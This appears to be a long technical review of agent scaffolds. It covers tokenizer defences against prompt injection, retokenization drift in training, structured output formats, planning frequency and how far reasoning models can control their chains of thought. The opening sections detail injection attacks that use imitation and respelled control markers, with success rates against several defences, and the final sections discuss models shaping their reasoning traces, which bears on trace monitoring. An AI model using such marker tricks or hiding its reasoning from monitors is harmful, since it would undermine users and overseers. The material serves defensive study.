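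An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found almost no effect of encoding on Qwen3-8B. It measured the probability of the harmful tool call at a fixed point in the output, and that probability was already above 99% in every case they examined. Zhan and colleagues got the same result with the same measurement, but the same change in encoding prevented more than half of the attacks when the model wrote its full response.

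The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark of longer tasks in which the attack has to achieve its goal, not just prompt a tool call. The gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Zhan and colleagues also tried imitations built only from the tool markers that the split_special_tokens option misses. These attacks were weaker, but encoding the markers as ordinary tokens still reduced their success by 9 to 20 points.

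### What the tokenizer can't prevent

Text that only looks like a marker can influence a model. Yang and colleagues placed the same hidden instruction behind different imitation markers and measured how often five models followed it. The system message described the task but did not warn about instructions in the data. The figures are average success rates in per cent, and those for imitation tool results come from only two models.

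| What precedes the instruction | No defence | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Imitation user message | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Imitation system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Imitation tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

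Misspelled markers worked almost as well as real ones, and no defence had any effect on them. For imitation user messages, the markers' appearance added about 30 points to the success rate, while the control tokens added only 7. Stripping worked better against these messages than nameless tokenization because it removes the visible markers as well as the control tokens.

Nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of imitation system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues point out that without the control tokens, the imitation stays inside the user's message. Some models may ignore a system message that appears in an odd place but follow the same words in a user's request.

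The 7-point effect for user messages is much smaller than Zhan and colleagues' gaps of around 60 points, probably because the models in Yang and colleagues' test were already more likely to follow the text. A hidden instruction without any markers worked 62% of the time in that test, which left little for control tokens to add. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, plain instructions nearly stopped working on Llama-3.1-8B, but an imitation user message still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced that rate to 50.0%, and on Ministral-3-8B it reduced the rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. A tokenizer defence is therefore most useful alongside other defences, since instructions that use control tokens can still work when a warning stops plain text.

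Attackers can also adapt by respelling the markers. Zhan and colleagues encoded all reserved markers as ordinary tokens and then searched over a hundred alternative spellings for each of four models. With the best spelling for each model, the attack's success rate came within 2 to 12 points of the rate without a defence. They tested these spellings on new tasks, so the result isn't just luck in the search. Although the encoder keeps all text from becoming control tokens, it can't guarantee that the model ignores that text.

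Developers can train the model to treat data differently from instructions. In StruQ (short for "structured queries"), a 2024 method by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, a program puts instructions and data into separate channels and filters the reserved markers out of the data. The developers then train the model to follow only the instruction channel. As with other forms of stripping, a note that contained a stray tag looks the same after filtering as one that never did, whereas Zhan and colleagues' encoder keeps the difference.

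Yang and colleagues didn't test StruQ, but they tried nameless tokenization with two later methods that build the separation into the numbers a model uses to represent each token. With the stronger method, ASIDE, almost no attack succeeded, so nameless tokenization could barely improve on it. However, accuracy on harmless tasks was 74.7% with ASIDE, compared with 86.1% for the same base model without it. With the other method, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of imitation user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised the rate for imitation system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%, which is a good reason to test these defences together before combining them.

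Tokenizer defences apply only to markers that have a reserved token. The plan and reflect tags in a developer's prompt are ordinary text, so no change of encoding can distinguish a real tag from a copy in a supplier's note. The program can avoid mistaking a copy for a real tag by looking for phases only in text that the model wrote, though the copy may still affect the model.

### Re-encoding an agent's history

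An agent's own output also comes back to it as input, because each request contains the conversation so far. If the program stores the conversation as text, it has to encode that text again on every turn, and the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the model generated. If the invoice agent quotes the stray tag in ordinary tokens, a standard tokenizer can turn the quotation into a control token on the next turn. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) saw this happen to three outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which had spelled out a special token.

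Retokenizing text can also change the tokens in ordinary words. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post written with the team behind the training software Agent Lightning, gives the example of "HAVING", which a model may write as "H" and "AVING" but the tokenizer encodes as "HAV" and "ING".

This matters most in reinforcement learning, which makes the tokens the model chose more or less likely. If the program has re-encoded the text, training adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. Algorithms can often correct for small differences between the model that wrote an output and the model in training by comparing their probabilities for the same token. According to vLLM, they can't correct for drift from re-encoding, because the tokens themselves differ.

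The post describes two other causes, both of which can change the text as well as the tokens. The software that runs the agent and the software that trains it may use slightly different chat templates. The program may also convert a tool call into a data object and then write it back as text with different spacing. Some parsers also repair broken tool calls. If the invoice agent omits a closing bracket and the parser adds it, the trainer receives a correct call, and the agent never learns to avoid the mistake.

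Hugging Face proposes a simple rule for training, which is never to re-encode tokens that the program has decoded. The training program follows it like this:

1. It stores the tokens the model writes, exactly as the model wrote them.
2. It decodes a copy to look for a tool call, and uses the copy only for that purpose.
3. It runs the tool and encodes the result as a new message, with the template's markers around it.
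4. It adds the new tokens to the end of the stored ones and sends everything back to the model.

The program also tracks which tokens came from the model and which from the tool, so it can leave the tool's tokens out of the loss. But the third step still encodes outside text, and a standard tokenizer would turn the stray tag on the invoice into a control token. The rule therefore doesn't replace nameless tokenization.

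The method works only if adding a tool result leaves the template's earlier output unchanged. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and found one exception, Qwen3. Its template puts an empty think section before the latest tool call and removes it once a result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

Other training systems follow the same approach. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), earlier turns keep their original tokens and the program encodes only new messages. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), the agent exchanges ordinary messages with a server that does all the encoding and overrides any tokens the agent supplies. *Agent Lightning v1.0* recommends that a trainer join requests into one training example only if the later request begins with the exact tokens of the earlier one and the joined version preserves what the model read.

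The size of the harm is less clear. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the outputs of four models on arithmetic and word problems, at most 5.2% of the outputs and 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting. They then deliberately split tokens in a small model that was learning to add, to see how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a training update 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of examples. That is a large shift, but it took about fifty times as many token changes as re-encoding caused.

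They also trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics problems. One model in each pair trained on the original tokens, and the other on a version with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Their average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true effect could be zero.

For agents, changes to the text may be a bigger problem than changes to the tokens alone. Dong and Qin tried nine ways of converting a tool call to data and back to text, and all nine changed the text. They chose these cases themselves, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does suggest that developers should check tool calls first.

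Even careful storage doesn't help when an agent deliberately edits its history. Some agents replace old turns with a summary, and OpenAI's format for gpt-oss deletes old reasoning. The model then continues from a conversation that it never wrote in that form. Hugging Face's workaround is to treat everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and train only on what the model writes afterwards. If the last edit in a long run comes shortly before the answer, this may leave only a few hundred of tens of thousands of tokens to train on.

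## Does a fixed format make agents better or worse at their tasks?

Early experiments suggested that strict output formats make models worse at reasoning. Later experiments traced most of that loss to how researchers had worded the prompts and scored the answers. A format that requires a planning phase before every action makes an agent use far more tokens than one that plans now and then, and the agent may do no better.

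### The case against strict formats

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on the same tasks while varying how strictly the output format was restricted. In the least strict condition, the model answered in ordinary text. In a stricter one, the prompt asked for JSON with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. In the strictest, called JSON mode, the provider's software also forced the output to be valid JSON, presumably by masking.

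The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, so "Ada Bob Carl Dev" gives "ablv". In DDXPlus, it picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

| Task | Model | Ordinary text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
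| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Strict formats mostly hurt performance on the two reasoning tasks but helped with diagnosis. Tam and colleagues suggest that a format helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers. They conclude that stricter formats generally do more damage to reasoning.

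"Let Me Speak Freely?" concludes that parsing errors are not the main reason models lose accuracy when they must answer in a fixed format. This is right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell by 27 points although only 0.13% of its JSON outputs failed to parse. The conclusion is less convincing for two other models. When the prompt asked for JSON, Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points on GSM8K and 60% of its outputs failed to parse, while Llama 3 8B lost 26 points and 23% of its outputs failed. Parsing errors would also explain why Llama did better in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, than with the prompt alone.

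The wording of the request also mattered. When the prompt asked for JSON but didn't specify the fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K, slightly above its score when answering in ordinary text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%.

### Answering before reasoning

The near-zero scores on Last Letter have a simple explanation, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In JSON mode, every one of its responses put the answer field before the reasoning field. Here are two outputs that the invoice agent might write, one in each order:

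```
{"answer": 2880,
 "reason": "Each invoice is for £1,440. Both have the number 2041, so the second is a copy."}

{"reason": "Each invoice is for £1,440. Both have the number 2041, so the second is a copy.",
 "answer": 1440}
```

A language model writes from left to right and can't revise what it has already written. In the first output, the agent gives a total before comparing the invoice numbers in writing, so it identifies the duplicate only after the wrong total is in place. In the second, it writes the comparison first and can use it to produce the total. Both outputs are valid JSON with the same two fields, so a parser would accept either.

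The Last Letter comparison was therefore between a model that reasoned before it answered and one that didn't, so it is weak evidence about the effect of JSON itself. Tam and colleagues later tried GPT-4o mini with a newer service that enforces a full schema, which specifies the fields and their types. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in ordinary text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, compared with 83.1%.

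A reasoning model is less likely to make this mistake because it can work out the total in its trace before it writes the first field. Developers who turn reasoning off to save money lose that protection, so they should put the reasoning field first.

### The replies

Will Kurt disputed the results in *Say What You Mean*, writing on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. He objected mainly that the constrained and unconstrained conditions were not comparable. His employer had a commercial interest, but the field order on Last Letter supports his objection.

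Other researchers accepted that formats could hurt performance and looked for ways to avoid this. In 2025, Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues introduced CRANE, a method that lets the model reason freely and constrains only its answer. They also proved that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning reduces what a model can compute. The intuition is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't solve a long problem if it has to answer immediately.

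Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, proposed a similar method in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, after which a grammar constrains its output. Hosted reasoning models already work similarly, reasoning freely before giving a constrained answer.

### Changing only the mask

In October 2026, four of the same researchers tested whether masking had caused the losses at all. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, distinguish three kinds of constraint:

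- A format constraint fixes the form of the output, such as JSON with certain fields, and allows any text inside them.
- A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as a five-letter answer to a Last Letter question with four names.
- A reasoning constraint restricts the reasoning itself, for example by making it start with a set phrase.

They first show that masking an answer can't make the correct one less likely, as long as the grammar permits it and the prompt and reasoning stay the same:

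```
p_masked(correct) = p(correct) / Z
```

Z is the product of one sum for each token of the correct answer, where each sum adds up the probabilities of all the tokens the grammar permits at that point. Each sum is at most 1, so Z is too. Suppose the invoice agent has finished reasoning and would write "1440" with probability 0.6, "2880" with probability 0.15, and otherwise a sentence that the program can't read. If each number is one token, a grammar that accepts only numbers makes Z equal to 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the chance of the right total rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

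This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, which is a loss relative to retrying, not to leaving the model unmasked. The proof doesn't apply if the grammar excludes the right answer, as it did with "Pay once". It also doesn't cover a grammar that restricts the reasoning, because that could remove either good or bad reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the tasks, and the largest only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. For each output format, they kept the prompt fixed and turned the constraints on one at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on Last Letter with no constraint, with a format constraint, and with both format and validity constraints. In the middle column, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the last, it reasons in free text and then answers in JSON, as in *Thinking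 Before Constraining*.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, JSON answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 8.4 → 9.8 | 54.2 → 55.0 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 → 61.6 → 69.1 | 50.1 → 63.0 → 75.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2 → 0.2 → 0.2 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 → 55.8 → 56.7 | 55.2 → 56.4 → 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 → 83.8 → 87.3 | 83.3 → 83.6 → 88.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 → 1.8 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 71.0 |
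| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 → 75.6 → 79.6 | 72.0 → 72.0 → 76.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 → 35.8 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 42.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 → 86.7 → 88.9 | 87.6 → 87.6 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 → 92.7 → 93.3 | 93.9 → 94.7 → 95.7 |

The mask never lowered a score in this table. With free reasoning, the format constraint added 1.6 points on average, mostly because of one model, and the validity constraint added another 8.3. Llama3-8B gained the most from a validity constraint, at 17.4 points. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday" as its answer. When the answer was limited to four letters, it wrote "aady".

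Some of the large gains with JSON reflect strict grading. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when it had to reason in JSON without a mask, and 86.7% with both constraints. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers, which many programs would strip off.

Validity constraints help only when the developer knows something about the answer that the model gets wrong, so they wouldn't catch the duplicate invoice.

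Another of their experiments shows that the mask has to match the prompt. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A grammar that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while one that banned them and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" or "Disappointing" lowered it by 6 to 9 points. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering out banned words, but it also shows how much a mismatch between prompt and grammar can reduce accuracy.

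### The cost that remains

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent harm from constrained decoding to unequal prompts and output formats. Their data support this, but a format can still lower accuracy when the masking itself does no harm. With decoding constrained in both cases, nine models averaged 3.8 points less on GSM8K when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in free text. The loss was 12.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and at most 2 points for the four Qwen models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On Last Letter, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% inside JSON and 71.0% in free text.

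JSON may lower scores partly because some models write less reasoning inside a JSON field. On Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens in JSON and 157 with free reasoning. But shorter reasoning doesn't always lower scores much. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B wrote 164 tokens in JSON and 281 with free reasoning, and lost only 1.2 points.

For an agent, the safer design is therefore to leave the think phase as free text and apply a detailed grammar only to the act phase. Switching to a grammar at the end of the reasoning added fewer than 15 tokens in these experiments. Having a second model convert the answer to JSON also worked, but requires another model call.

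The third kind of constraint had mixed effects. Nguyen and colleagues forced the models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On problems from AIME 2026, three models gained 1 to 2.5 points, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%, a drop of about two problems out of thirty. Differences this small could easily be noise.

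All the models in this study ran with their built-in thinking turned off, and most runs limited reasoning to 600 tokens. The Qwen3.5 models date from 2026, so the results aren't confined to old systems like GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the tasks were short questions with one or two output fields, so the results don't show what happens over an agent run of hundreds of turns.

### How often should an agent plan?

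Compulsory phases are a burden even when the format itself is harmless, because the model has to fill them. In ReAct, for example, the model writes a thought before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents benefit from planning this often.

One experiment varied how often an agent planned in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses one action at a time. When it plans, it first writes the plan between plan tags, and the plan stays in its context until a new one replaces it. Llama 3.3 70B, without any extra training, played 100 games under each condition. Its average reward was 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step.

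Planning every four steps took about 11,500 tokens per game, 20 times as many as never planning. Planning at every step took about 38,800, 69 times as many as never planning, for almost the same reward.

This is probably because a new plan can interrupt a good one. Paglieri and colleagues also had the model find a route through a network of points when it could see only the nearby ones, and counted how often it returned to the point it had just left. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and agents that never planned also did it often. Agents that planned occasionally did it less.

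They describe the decision to plan as a comparison of two quantities:

```
benefit = expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the current plan
cost    = tokens + delay + instability
```

The agent should plan only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In the invoice task, a new plan is very useful once the agent has spotted the duplicate. If the agent then only has to report the total, another plan would add nothing, but a scaffold with a compulsory plan phase on every turn would still require one.

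How often an agent should plan depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best on the route-finding task with no plan or with a single plan at the start. In Crafter, it did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan tag with the thinking tags from its training. Developers who add their own phases to a reasoning model should check for this confusion.

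### Training an agent to choose

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70-billion-parameter model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained on the game's rewards through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained versions that never planned, using the same games with the plans removed.

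| Training of the 8B model | Planning | Average reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Imitation only | Agent chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Agent chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Both | Agent chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

With both kinds of training, the agent that chose when to plan earned 30% more reward than the one that never planned, and used about twice as many tokens. When trained without examples to imitate, the agent that could choose to plan wrote over 10,000 tokens per game and earned less than one that couldn't plan.

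The best small agent also beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's top score of 0.379 while using 85% fewer tokens. This is a good result for training on the game, but it isn't a fair test of planning because only the small model was trained on it.

Even the best agent's plans were often of little use. A second model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, abandoned another 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat, and did neither with the remaining 39%.

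The advantage of planning may also shrink with more training. The September 2025 version of *Learning When to Plan* reported that the planning and non-planning agents levelled off at similar points. In another experiment, a penalty on planning tokens made agents plan less, with little effect on their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent may absorb the plans into its ordinary choice of actions.

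Explicit plans still gave people a way to help the agent. When a person supplied the plans, the fully trained agent finished the game by collecting a diamond after about twenty attempts, which no agent had managed alone.

### Planning in research agents

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that search the web, read pages and run code. Its system, SR²AM, decides on each turn whether to make a plan. A plan describes the current situation, proposes an action and predicts the resulting situation, and it can continue for several steps. The system still uses free-form reasoning alongside the plans.

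SR²AM is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 10,787 examples, made by collecting reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and having another model add plans where they seemed necessary. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and correct format. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web search, it averaged 71.3% and used 5,518 reasoning tokens per task. MiroThinker, an agent of the same size with unrestricted reasoning, scored about three points higher, at 74.2%, but used about twice as many tokens (11,295).

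It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the plans, since the two agents differ in their training data and much else. A better test is what happens when one part of the training examples is missing. These results come from 330 questions, with three runs of each, before reinforcement learning:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| No free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
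| Plans in unstructured text | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan on every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No limit on plan length for web tasks | 65.3% | 4,829 |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning, no added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |

Removing free-form reasoning lowers accuracy by about 20 points, far more than any other change in the table, so the structured plans can't replace it. The other differences are 1.3 or 1.4 points, equivalent to four or five questions. Even if all 990 runs were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2 points, so the data don't establish Deng and colleagues' conclusion that every component contributes. Adding the plans also increased token use by 28% compared with DeepSeek's original reasoning.

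Deng and colleagues report larger gains for an earlier version of SR²AM with 8 billion parameters. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 56.2% and used 34% fewer tokens than an unstructured model, which scored 47.6%. But SR²AM had already learned from a stronger model's examples, while the unstructured model started from plain Qwen3-8B. When they trained both kinds of model on examples, the structured ones led by 1.2 to 3.5 points. That comparison was still uneven, because OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reasoning in the structured examples, while GPT-4.1 filled it in afterwards for the others.

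SR²AM also plans much more often than the best agents in Crafter. After reinforcement learning, it skipped planning on 13.6% of turns, down from 15.6%. The bigger change was in plan length, with the share of plans extending at least two steps ahead rising from 5.3% to 14.9%. The difference from Crafter makes sense if a plan's value depends on new information. One step in a game may reveal almost nothing, while one web search can return several pages that change what the agent should do next.

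The evidence for phases comes mostly from small or older models. RLVMR's gains from rewarding tagged steps also came from a 7-billion-parameter model. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 78.3% with the same tools and no prescribed phases. None of these studies adds phases to a model that strong, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 would gain anything from them.

### Seven right answers out of 53

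A small test can make a scaffold look better than it is. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent with seven phases. Among other things, the agent extracts facts from the question, writes a plan, carries out each step, verifies the result and reviews its stored plans. Running on Qwen3-8B, it was tested on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It scored 13.2% in one mode and 9.4% in two others, a difference of two questions.

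The agent with the higher score got seven answers right, and the others got five. That agent also had up to three attempts at each question and could revise its plans after a wrong answer, while the others had one attempt. Counting only its first attempt at each question, it got six right, one more than the others.

With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 25% for seven right answers and from about 4% to 20% for five. Each run would need roughly 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 9.4% and 13.2%. Lawton and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't claim that their stored plans improved accuracy.

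Every run used the seven phases, so even a larger sample wouldn't show whether they help. Testing that would require a run with the same model and tools but no phases. The traces do show some ways phases can fail. Sometimes a step saved its result under a different name from the one the next step looked for. The verifier then reported the result as missing, or the plan stopped because no step could run. The most common failure, however, was a web search that returned the wrong information or none, and a better plan wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

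## Do reasoning models follow a format imposed on their thinking?

A format instruction can apply to a reasoning model's answer or to the reasoning trace before it. The invoice agent will usually comply if a developer asks for its answer in JSON, but if the developer asks it to divide its trace into plan, think and reflect sections, it may well begin "Okay, the user wants a total" and never write a tag. Researchers have mostly tested simpler rules for traces, such as writing only in capitals, and most models broke even those.

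Reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions about the answer. *MathIF*, a 2025 benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, found that models trained to reason at length often followed such instructions less well. *When Thinking Fails*, published the same year by Xiaomin Li and colleagues, found that prompting models to reason before answering lowered compliance on two benchmarks. Neither study measured whether the reasoning itself followed a rule.

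### The same rule in the trace and in the reply

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu et al., 2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 problems, from school mathematics to graduate-level science. Each problem came with one of six instructions for the reasoning: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, wrap everything in JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. A program then checked whether the reasoning trace followed the instruction.

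For comparison, the models also had to write their reasoning in the visible reply, between "EXTERNALIZED" tags, and follow the same instructions there. This is close to a scaffold with a visible think phase. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the reply and 15.6% in the trace. Qwen3-235B complied most often in both, at 78.7% and 25.0%.

The results for the reasoning trace varied widely by instruction. All six models scored zero on the two instructions that concern the form of the whole text, JSON and capitals. In its visible reply, however, GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time. Of the six instructions, JSON is the closest to a tagged scaffold, since both require a model to open a structure before it starts to reason and close it at the end.

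Models did best on the language instructions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and every model scored above 27%. However, 14 of the 52 asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would have scored 27% without following any instruction. The word limits were also easy to meet by chance, because Kwon and colleagues set them at a length that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would stay under. A model that always wrote in English, and as briefly as GPT-OSS-120B, could have ignored every instruction and still scored about 8% overall, which is about half the average of 15.6%.

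Kwon and colleagues tested whether models failed because they didn't know which text counted as reasoning. Naming the think tags in the prompt made no significant difference for the three models tested. Average compliance did rise, by 16.6 points, when a program told the models that their trace had broken the instruction and asked them to try again, though no model reached 45%. Part of that gain came from the word-limit instruction, because models often reasoned more briefly the second time.

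Fine-tuning also improved compliance. Kwon and colleagues took traces from GPT-OSS-20B, edited them to follow the instructions, and trained the model on 238 of them. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the problems fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance with instructions to write in capitals rose from 0% to 35%, but for JSON it rose only from 0% to 9%. With another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. A developer who wants sections inside the trace can probably train a model to write them, but should check how the training affects the accuracy of its answers.

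### What makes a trace easier to control

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, ran a larger test called CoT-Control, in collaboration with OpenAI. Each of its 14,076 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to leave something out, add something or change the style. Chen and colleagues call the ability to follow these instructions controllability.

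*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its answers. According to the paper's conference abstract, it complied 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". No leading model scored above 15.4% for its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it.

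Several factors affected the scores:

- *Size.* Larger models did somewhat better in two families of open models, although the gains tapered off among the largest.
- *Reasoning training.* Chen and colleagues tested successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Scores also fell after reasoning training in four model families.
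- *Length.* Models complied less when they had a larger budget for reasoning.
- *Difficulty.* Models complied less on harder problems.

Length matters partly because a longer trace gives the model more places to break a rule, just as a longer run has more turns that can go wrong.

Difficulty probably matters because a model needs its trace to solve a hard problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that it can solve an easy one without writing the steps down, which leaves it free to write something else. In ReasonIF, all six models also complied less on harder problem sets. After adjusting for trace length, easier sets still correlated with higher compliance, but the correlation was only 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, and each model's correlation used just five problem sets.

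Prompting made little difference in CoT-Control. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points. An automatic search found prompts that worked on the instructions used in the search but transferred poorly to new instructions.

### The newest models

In March 2026, OpenAI described low controllability as a general feature of reasoning models, but its own models soon became an exception. The figures below come from CoT-Control. Only rows with the same trace length are comparable.

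| Model | Traces | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All lengths | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | All lengths | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | All lengths | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first three figures appear in a research note by Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), written with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The next two are from the GPT-5.4 system card, as reported in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A single number can be misleading, since GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% overall but almost nothing on long traces.

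The last three come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Astra led on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction in the test. One instruction, given with a physics problem, was to alternate capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 wrote about whether it had to obey and then reasoned normally, while Astra alternated from the first word and still solved the problem. Another instruction was not to reason about the question at all. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then correctly answered with the name of an official.

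Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas the OLMo model's fell. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the content of the traces, and has ruled out changes to the model's architecture as the main cause. Astra also got better at answering without written reasoning as its controllability rose. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for easy problems, since more problems are easy for a stronger model.

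In a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The earlier finding that reasoning training reduces controllability therefore does not always hold.

A little deliberate training can also raise controllability. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each, using ReasonIF's instructions, and then tested them on CoT-Control. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The two tests share one instruction, about capital letters, but the gain was still 5.0 points without it. Because 240 examples are unlikely to teach a new skill, the models could probably already follow such instructions to some extent but rarely did.

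### "Okay"

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, October 2026) examines where reasoning traces first break an instruction. It tests eight instructions and scores each trace from 0 to 1, usually by the share of the text that complies. For four of the instructions, including writing in capitals and numbering sentences, about 98% of the failures began at the first token.

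Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B nearly always begin their reasoning traces with "Okay". Without any instruction about their reasoning, the probability is 99.89% for Qwen3-32B and 99.52% for OLMo-3.1-32B. With such an instruction in the prompt, it is still 99.40% and 98.48%. "Alright" accounts for almost all of the rest.

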